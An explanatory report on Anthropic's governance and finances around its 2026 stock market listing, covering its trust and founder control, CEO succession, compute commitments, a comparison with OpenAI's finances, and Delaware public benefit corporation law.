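The trust is likely to gain influence when the founders leave. It currently needs the nominating committee's consent to fill the seat that completes its majority, so it has to negotiate with the founders. If that requirement remains after they leave, directors elected by the trust could come to dominate the committee, leaving the trust with little need to negotiate.

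Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust fails. The trust's designers, Morley and colleagues, called it "a kind of modest experiment", and the prospectus covers the case where the trust's Class T share ends up with someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

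This would be a weak defence. The new holder of the share could elect most of the directors, who would decide how to balance humanity's interests against the shareholders'. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over that balance if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so many investors could sue. People affected by the company's conduct could not sue unless they were also shareholders.

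Investors may threaten the trust or correct it, depending on how well the trustees act. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) studied a company whose independent guardians, in their view, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this danger can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" over its trustees. They give good reason to worry that a body that outlives the founders may not remain wise, but they don't show that investors would use the switch only against foolish trustees.

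### Replacing the chief executive is a separate problem

None of these rules names a successor to Dario Amodei, and the board would choose one. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish guidelines that cover management succession, but Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, which has no such rule.

Daniela Amodei is the most obvious stand-in for her brother, Dario. She is the president, chairs the board, and had both the chief technology officer and the chief architect reporting to her in November 2025, according to Observer. She would be a natural choice if he fell ill. But if the board dismissed him against his will, it would be asking his sister to replace him, and would face much the same difficulty as OpenAI did with Brockman.

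A dismissed chief executive might also keep a good deal of power. Under the reported terms, a founder leaves Founder LLC after quitting or being removed for cause. If the board dismissed Amodei only because it disagreed with his strategy, he could apparently keep his vote in the LLC. He could also stay on the board as long as three other founders agreed with him, because the Class F share carries the right to fill his seat. His successor would then report to a board that included him, which many good candidates would refuse to do.

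The reverse case is easier. Amodei could voluntarily step down as chief executive, stay at Anthropic in another role and keep his place in Founder LLC. Control would not change, and a new chief executive could learn the job while the founders still had the votes to block a takeover. Anthropic's rules suit this kind of handover well, but they don't require or encourage it.

### What happens to other companies that lose a founder

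Few founders still run their companies at an IPO. Noam Wasserman, in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), studied 212 American startups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and that fewer than a quarter led their companies to an IPO.

A founder's worth is hard to measure by comparing companies that replaced their founder with companies that didn't, because boards often replace founders when the business is already in trouble. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide avoided this problem in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013) by studying founders' deaths. They compared more than 500 young Norwegian firms whose founders had died with similar firms whose founders had lived. On average, a founder's death cut sales by about 60% and jobs by about 17%. Two years later, about 20% fewer of the affected firms had survived.

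Michael Ewens and Matt Marx reached a more encouraging result in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), which found that replacing founders improved the performance of American startups with venture capital. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder did worse. To isolate the effect of the replacement, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Such changes make outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unrelated to how well any one startup is doing.

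The two findings are compatible. When the owner of a small firm dies suddenly, nobody else may know the customers, while a venture capitalist who replaces a founder has usually found somebody better suited to running a larger company. Preparation could explain much of the difference, and OpenAI's directors had prepared very little in 2023.

These figures don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Norwegian firms were mostly tiny, and a developer with thousands of employees and several founders will not lose 60% of its sales because one founder dies. The American companies are more comparable, but their investors could replace a founder without risking a mass departure, whereas most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board removed Sam Altman. Both studies also measure only business performance, so a succession at Anthropic would count as a success if the new chief executive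 doubled revenue but abandoned the company's purpose.

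## Can revenue cover what the companies have promised to spend?

Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion by 2030. Anthropic can cover the next year's payments from revenue and savings. After that, its revenue must keep growing fast, though not nearly as fast as it has so far. OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic, and its investors have become harder to persuade.

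### How AI developers earn money

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, measured in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a software firm whose coding assistants read and write 50 million tokens a day pays $500 a day, and nothing on days when it switches them off. Usage-based payments brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

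Revenue from usage can grow very fast because a customer can spend ten times as much without signing a new contract. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even counting those who cut back or left. But customers can also reduce their use without anyone's agreement, so this revenue could fall as quickly as it rose.

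Subscription revenue is steadier because subscribers pay the same fee however much they use the service, and a developer with millions of them can predict fairly well how many will cancel. But someone who uses the service all day costs more to serve than someone who opens it twice a week, so developers limit how much subscribers can use.

Large companies often sign contracts that commit them to spending a certain amount. These contracts give a developer some revenue it can count on, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that the customer's usage affects when Anthropic can record that revenue. But Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could stop spending.

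Advertising lets a developer earn revenue from users who don't pay. This matters most to OpenAI, which says that 1.2 billion people use its products every week and nearly 100 million of them, about 8%, pay. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Advertising revenue depends on keeping a large audience, and advertisers tend to cut their budgets in a recession.

Government work is small by comparison. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Agencies can remain customers for decades, but politics can end the relationship suddenly. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

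Anthropic's revenue also depends on a few big buyers. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Anthropic has since added many large accounts, and more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. Losing either of the two customers from 2025 would still hurt, and a firm that builds Claude into its own product can often switch to a competitor's model.

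### What it costs to train and serve the models

Anthropic spent an estimated $104 for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). About $15 went to running Claude for paying customers, $19 to marketing and fees to the partners that sell Claude, and at least $36 to computing for training, research and Anthropic's own work. Everything else, including most of the staff, cost about $34. Anthropic therefore made a small operating loss (a loss before financing and taxes).

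A year earlier, running Claude for customers had cost $88 of every $100 in revenue. Serving customers is now very profitable, which answers an old doubt about whether AI companies lose money on every question. The company as a whole is less profitable because it also has to keep paying to train new models. A developer that stopped training would save a lot of money for a few months, but its model would then be outdated.

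Each employee is expensive, but there are few of them. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and over $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee. Computing costs determine whether it makes a profit, and they are the hardest costs to adjust. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Their profits shrink if they buy too much, and customers run into usage limits and try a competitor if they buy too little.

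### From profit to loss in one quarter

Anthropic's results for 2026 come from the prospectus, as amended on 2 November. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, full year | $4.58 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion |
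| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The 2025 accounts are audited. Quarterly results in a prospectus normally aren't, but investors can sue a company that misstates them, so they are more reliable than figures from a press release or an unnamed source.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports Anthropic's two main explanations for its third-quarter loss. The company spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity from its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

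The short-term computing is more worrying. Anthropic's computing bill was about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third. Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply, and if so, paying extra for a few months may be a sensible way to keep them. But its revenue grew by nearly half from the second quarter to the third without producing a profit.

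### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was $1.26 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may convert the loan into 100 million shares. At $10 a share, those shares are worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $50, they are worth $5 billion. Accounting rules can require the company to treat the extra $4 billion as an increase in what it owes, and therefore as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anything. Once the investor converts, the debt disappears and further rises in the share price no longer cause these losses.

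Changes in the value of Anthropic's notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss. A further $10.4 billion came mainly from how it had to record its financing deals with partners. Mowshowitz recommends treating the notes as if investors had already converted them, and counting the extra shares when valuing each share. This is a good way to read the accounts because it reflects how the notes reduce other shareholders' stakes in the company.

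Anthropic's investors record a corresponding gain. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Amazon received no cash from this gain, and neither the gain nor Anthropic's loss shows whether Anthropic can pay for its data centres.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months through September. At the end of that period, the company had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it still had most of its investors' money even before its stock market listing brought in more.

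### What falls due, and when

Anthropic's commitments come to $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest runs to 2045. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion gives an annual pace of about $67.8 billion. If revenue stopped growing, it would fall $2 billion short of the company's commitments for the next twelve months, not counting staff pay.

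Revenue is still growing, however. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* reports that Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion higher than a month earlier. In the third quarter, its costs other than computing were about $23 billion a year, not counting the donation charges. If those costs stayed at that level and Anthropic bought no computing beyond its commitments, it would need about $92 billion of revenue over the twelve months to cover its costs. Revenue would reach that total if it grew by 13% a quarter, and it grew by 47% in the third quarter.

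In September, Anthropic held almost twice as much money as it had committed to spend over the next year. It therefore looks unlikely to run short of cash before late 2027, even if growth is slower than expected.

The bills get larger after that. Anthropic's existing commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic could manage the later bills with even half of today's revenue, but by then it will surely have signed new contracts.

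### Which contracts Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic can leave few of its large contracts early. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. It must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic also owes Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses.

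The main exception is a contract with SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave for less than $4 billion more, but Elon Musk could also end the deal and take the capacity away when Anthropic needed it most.

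An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus showed $518 billion of planned spending over about a decade. (The Korea Times mistakenly described it as one year's spending.) About 80% of that sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has signed more contracts since, so the percentage may have changed. Some payments also depend on suppliers delivering the capacity, so Anthropic wouldn't owe them if a data centre never opened.

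These terms make it hard to save money by cutting research, as companies normally can when sales fall. About two-thirds of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal work in early 2026, but if it trained fewer models, it would still have to pay for most of the idle chips. It might rent some of them to other developers, though a slump in demand for AI would probably leave those developers with spare chips too. Anthropic would owe the same payments if it held back a model for safety reasons.

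### How suppliers lend Anthropic the money to buy from them

Some of the chips belong to companies set up only to own them. The research organisation Epoch AI describes one such arrangement for Google-designed chips supplied by the chipmaker Broadcom. Investors led by the investment firm Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never lend much against machines that have not been delivered. Anthropic leases the machines, and its payments repay the loans.

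A second deal, worth $63 billion, followed in October 2026. If Anthropic stops paying under this deal, the lenders can sell the equipment. If the sale raises less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the shortfall up to that level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the used chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic's survival.

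Anthropic can also pay Broadcom partly in convertible notes, issuing up to $42 billion of them to cover its lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. This would help Anthropic through a cash shortage, but its shareholders would give up more of the company when its share price was probably already low. It would weaken the founders' control less, because new shares don't dilute their special vote.

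### Suppliers, shareholders and rivals

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest another $20 billion. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in stages, if Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the stock market listing. Most of them sell Anthropic computing capacity or the chips it runs on.

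These deals can send money in a circle. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on that company's computers, the cloud company gets its cash back (less the cost of running the computers), $5 billion of sales to report, and a stake in the developer. The developer gets real computing power, but those sales aren't evidence that anyone outside the circle wants AI. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence of that, because it comes mostly from businesses that use Claude.

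Many of those businesses buy from Anthropic through cloud companies. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to a Reuters analysis. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026. Selling this way lets Anthropic reach customers who already have an account with Amazon or Google. It also shows Anthropic's prices to Google, which sells the competing Gemini models, and to Amazon, which has models of its own.

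Anthropic told investors that these relationships create "complex dynamics" that could harm its access to computing. A supplier short of chips might serve its own AI teams first. Anthropic has reduced this risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and moving work between them. Amazon's stake is also capped at 12% and carries no vote or board seat.

Amazon and Google would lose a customer, an investment and a popular product if Anthropic collapsed, so they would probably rather postpone its payments than bankrupt it. They could ask for something in return, such as lower prices or exclusive rights to a model. Their lack of voting rights would matter little, because Anthropic would need their agreement to stay in business.

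OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft. The writer Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the accounts are audited and show that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. About 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

### OpenAI's losses and its search for money

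OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was well ahead. OpenAI's 2026 figures are unaudited and come mostly from unnamed people who have seen its finances.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.58 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |
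| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | $131.9 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Computing commitments to the end of 2030 | Most of $447.5 billion | About $750 billion |

OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of the report, attributes this to computing agreements and hardware, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI's $100 billion would last two and a half years. If the 2027 forecast turns out to be too low by the same proportion as the February one, the money would last less than a year and a half.

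OpenAI says its sales are growing quickly, especially to businesses. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's claim that its total run rate rose by more than 70% in the third quarter and its run rate from business customers doubled. Revenue for the full quarter rose by only about 50%. The figures can differ because the run rate reflects sales at the end of the quarter.

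The move towards business customers makes sense for OpenAI. A company can spend thousands of dollars a year on AI agents for each of its programmers, whereas most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. But businesses compare prices, and Anthropic already sells mainly to them. Some businesses are also trying open models, which anyone can download and run. Pinterest told investors that open models trained on its own data had cut the cost of some tasks by more than 92%, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

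OpenAI has told investors to expect about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. It expected nearly $13 billion in the last quarter of 2026, so revenue would have to grow by about 30% in every quarter of 2027 to reach the forecast. That is roughly the growth it expected between the third and fourth quarters of 2026, so OpenAI is assuming that its growth rate won't slow as it gets larger.

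Investors have been less confident. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 31 October OpenAI had cut the amount to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling. It also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had raised about $11 billion. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise even the smaller sum and had given investors more time.

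Anthropic's listing made this harder, since OpenAI was asking many of the same investors for money just after they had bought Anthropic's shares. OpenAI has considered borrowing instead, but it has no credit rating, which could make loans more expensive. Investors were still offering it billions of dollars at eight times its October 2024 valuation, so these difficulties don't mean it is about to run out of money. But OpenAI plans to use up $40 billion in a year, so it has to keep persuading investors to fund it, which Anthropic currently doesn't have to do because its operations bring in cash.

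### How much growth would be enough?

Anthropic's existing commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. The table compares them with the company's revenue, assuming it grows steadily from the third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion.

| Revenue growth per year | Average annual revenue, October 2027 to 2030 | Commitments as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
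| None | $68 billion | 171% |
| 20% | $114 billion | 102% |
| 50% | $222 billion | 52% |
| 100% | $559 billion | 21% |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 21% a year just to match its commitments, with nothing left for staff, partners or other expenses. In the first nine months of 2026, the company spent about 57% of its revenue on computing and came close to breaking even. To keep the commitments at that share of revenue, it would need to grow about 46% a year. That could pay all its bills and still disappoint its shareholders. PitchBook (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, or growth of roughly 52% to 63% a year.

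The optimistic case is that 46% a year is modest for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter. According to Anthropic (2026), its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By October it was nine times that. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, so new data centres should let it sell more. Its existing customers have also greatly increased their spending. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic will easily be able to pay if exponential growth continues over the coming year.

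The same article describes how this could go wrong. Programmers were early to adopt AI, and demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may be close to saturation. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, but growth slowed in the third. Prices are also falling. Anthropic says a typical task costs about 40% less with its Opus 5.5 model than with the previous model. If customers' costs fall by that much, Anthropic has to sell about 67% more work to earn the same revenue. It has managed this so far only because customers kept finding more for Claude to do.

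Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If revenue fell 20% from its third-quarter level, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue a quarter, six times its third-quarter operating loss, and its contracts would let it offset little of that by cutting computing costs. Its reserves could carry it through one bad year, but it would not survive several years of slow growth after 2027 unless its suppliers agreed to wait for payment or investors put in more money.

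The optimistic case is stronger for the next two years, because Anthropic has the cash and its October figures show growth picking up again. Nobody has good evidence about the years after that. Few companies of Anthropic's size have ever kept growing by 46% a year for four years, but Anthropic's growth from $1 billion to $17 billion of quarterly revenue in one year was also rare.

OpenAI needs more to go right. If its $750 billion of computing costs covers 2026 to 2030 and it meets its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027, revenue would then have to grow by about 37% a year for the five-year total to match those costs. That would again leave nothing for other costs. If revenue grows by only 50% in 2027 instead of tripling, it would have to almost double each year from 2028 to 2030. If revenue falls short, OpenAI would have to borrow more, sell more shares or renegotiate its contracts.

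## What does a stock market listing change?

A listed company has to publish its accounts and describe its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Its share price moves every day, and its staff and early investors can eventually sell their shares. At most listed companies, shareholders can also vote out the directors or sell to a buyer who will replace them. Anthropic's founders kept enough votes to prevent this, so its new shareholders can put pressure on it mainly through the share price, which affects what its staff earn and how cheaply it can raise money.

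### The offerings of 2026

SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. The total reached $85.7 billion after the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy more shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, which rose to $93.5 billion after the underwriters used their option to buy more shares. It also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, mostly to its suppliers. The shares opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offering price.

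Anthropic's share price fell as low as $80.01 five days after its debut, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site. The fall may have had little to do with Anthropic, because worries about AI had already pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows on the day it listed. OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 and plans one for 2027.

### What outsiders learn, and what they can sue over

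American listed companies must publish results every quarter, have an outside firm audit their accounts once a year, and quickly report major events such as the departure of a chief executive. Anthropic now has to do all of this. OpenAI doesn't, so most of what the public knows about its 2026 finances comes from unnamed sources.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reviews a company's prospectus before the company can sell shares. The Legal 500 compared drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that Anthropic had deleted a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Anthropic also added warnings about its run rate, including that the figure counts revenue from customers it later cuts off for breaking its usage policy. The Legal 500 credits the SEC's staff with these changes, but this is an informed guess because the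 SEC had not yet released its letters to Anthropic.

Investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

These rules can cover promises about safety. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it tests every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. It skips the test once, a newspaper finds out, and the shares fall 10%. Investors who bought shares after the false statement could sue over their losses, and their lawyers could demand internal emails. If a private developer broke the same promise, far fewer investors could sue.

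The threat of lawsuits also gives a company a reason to promise less. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over general aspirations, so a company is safer saying that it "takes safety seriously" than promising a specific test. Listing could therefore lead a company to make fewer specific promises, while making those promises more reliable.

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told La Nación that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. He expects investors to ask many questions and the company to answer them because it wants their trust. This is plausible for anything that affects the share price. Investors are less likely to ask about a dangerous ability that hasn't yet cost Anthropic money, though they might if they feared lawsuits or new regulation.

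### When insiders can sell

A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after an IPO. It usually lasts 180 days and then ends for everyone at once, which can flood the market with shares. Anthropic instead spread the releases over many dates. The table shows the largest and earliest releases, as given in *Anthropic Aktie*.

| Date | Most shares that insiders can sell from then |
| --- | --- |
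| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| After the results for early 2027, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3 billion |

Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists many smaller share releases between and after the later dates. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for a year.

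These amounts are large compared with the 980 million shares in the original offering, which were about 7% of the company. Insiders also have big profits to protect. Early investors paid an average of $11.49 a share, so they would still have more than tripled their money if the price fell to $40. Nobody has to sell, and buyers could see the schedule in the prospectus, but the price could still fall if many insiders sold at once.

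Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most employees must use a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

This rule could help Anthropic keep sharing information with its staff. Trading on important information that the public doesn't have is illegal, so listed companies have a reason to tell employees less. If a researcher found that an unreleased model was dangerous, the news might move the share price. With sales fixed two months ahead, Anthropic can let more people discuss the problem without tempting them to sell before the public finds out.

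Being able to sell shares also changes what employees risk by leaving. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell their claims on the company's profits when the dismissal of Sam Altman put the sale in doubt. An Anthropic employee who has already sold $5 million of shares can more easily resign over a reckless decision. They can also more easily leave to start a competitor, and a company that loses its most experienced safety researchers may make worse decisions.

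### What Nasdaq lets a controlled company do

Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, and independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose board nominees. It waives these requirements for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

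Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, whose consent the trust needs to fill the board's seventh seat.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies for the exemption. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes it to the trust's power to elect most of the board, while The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' Class F share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemption would apply from listing. The difference has no practical effect yet, but if the trust's power is enough alone, Anthropic could keep the exemption after the founders' share ends, and its executives could keep helping to choose directors.

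### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public benefit, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A board could delay a model for six months because of a small risk to the public, or release it immediately because of a large expected profit, and justify either decision as balancing these interests.

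A court will treat directors who make such a choice as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning shares doesn't by itself make a director interested. Dario Amodei, whose stake of about 2% was worth more than $20 billion at the offering price, can therefore count as disinterested when he weighs safety against profit.

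At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit and on the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts about how well the company met them, and an overall assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so the company could aim to publish 20 safety papers a year, publish 25 and report success, even if its models had become more dangerous. A company can commit to an outside standard, but CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that the law requires no independent audit of the mission.

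Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and a listing greatly reduces the stake they need to do so. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares, so 2% would have cost about $22 billion at the offering price. Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A wealthy individual who cares about AI safety could buy that much and sue, and smaller investors could pool their holdings to do the same.

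Winning the lawsuit would be much harder. The shareholders would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have made the same decision. They might also get no money, though they could still ask for a court order. Under Delaware law, failing to balance competing interests isn't a breach of loyalty or good faith unless there was a conflict of interest, and companies can generally excuse their directors from paying damages for lesser failures.

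OpenAI is private, so its shareholders still need 2% of its shares to sue over how it balances profit and the public good. But its agreements with Delaware and California also give the two states' attorneys general a role in holding it to its promises. Anthropic relies on its trust and its shareholders to enforce its mission. SpaceX's shareholders cannot sue over how xAI balances profit and the public good, because SpaceX has no duty to balance them.

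### The first Delaware ruling

Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013, but no court there ruled on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students and was short of cash in early 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Two existing investors lent it money they could convert into shares, which would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, alleging that the directors hadn't properly checked whether anyone would offer better terms.

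When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, their aim must be to get shareholders the best price they reasonably can. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain that the judge held this cannot be the only aim at a public benefit corporation. He dismissed the claims because the shareholders had not adequately challenged the decision as uninformed or conflicted. (Simmerman also helped draft Anthropic's trust.)

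Gadinis argues, for example, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong person to own the company, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought it was worth. The ruling gives Anthropic's directors a strong defence if they turn down a similar offer.

But the shareholders in the MPower case wanted more money. No Delaware court has yet ruled on a claim by shareholders accusing a public benefit corporation's board of putting too much weight on profit. The protection for informed directors would apply to that claim too, so the law allows a board to put its mission first but doesn't require it to.

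A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the voting shares for this. It required the same majority to become one, as Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. The current law has neither rule, so the board's agreement and a simple majority are enough unless the company's founding document requires more. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so the directors elected by the trust could be the main obstacle to such a change.

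A listed company would at least have to drop its public benefit status openly, by announcing the vote and sending its shareholders an explanation. xAI was not listed when it gave up that status, and hardly anyone noticed for a year.

### How listing can push a company towards profit

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that listed companies tend to care less about the harm they do than their shareholders would like. The paper calls this "amoral drift".

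In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Society is better off with the clean choice, since $150 minus $60 is only $90. A shareholder who puts weight λ on the damage, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full, votes for the clean choice if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ has to be greater than 5/6. Suppose most of the shareholders care that much. The company stays clean, and the market values it at $100.

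A buyer who cares only about money now offers $130 for the whole company and says that anyone who refuses will later have to sell at a price that values the company at $110 (both prices are invented). A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed should sell now to avoid the lower price. One who expects it to fail should also sell, because she can buy her shares back at the old price. Her own shares won't decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it. Everyone sells, and the buyer pays $130 for a company that will make $150 by polluting.

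A rich environmentalist can't easily do the reverse, because he would have to pay $150 for the polluting company, which would be worth only $100 after he cleaned it up. Takeovers are therefore more likely to make companies dirtier than cleaner.

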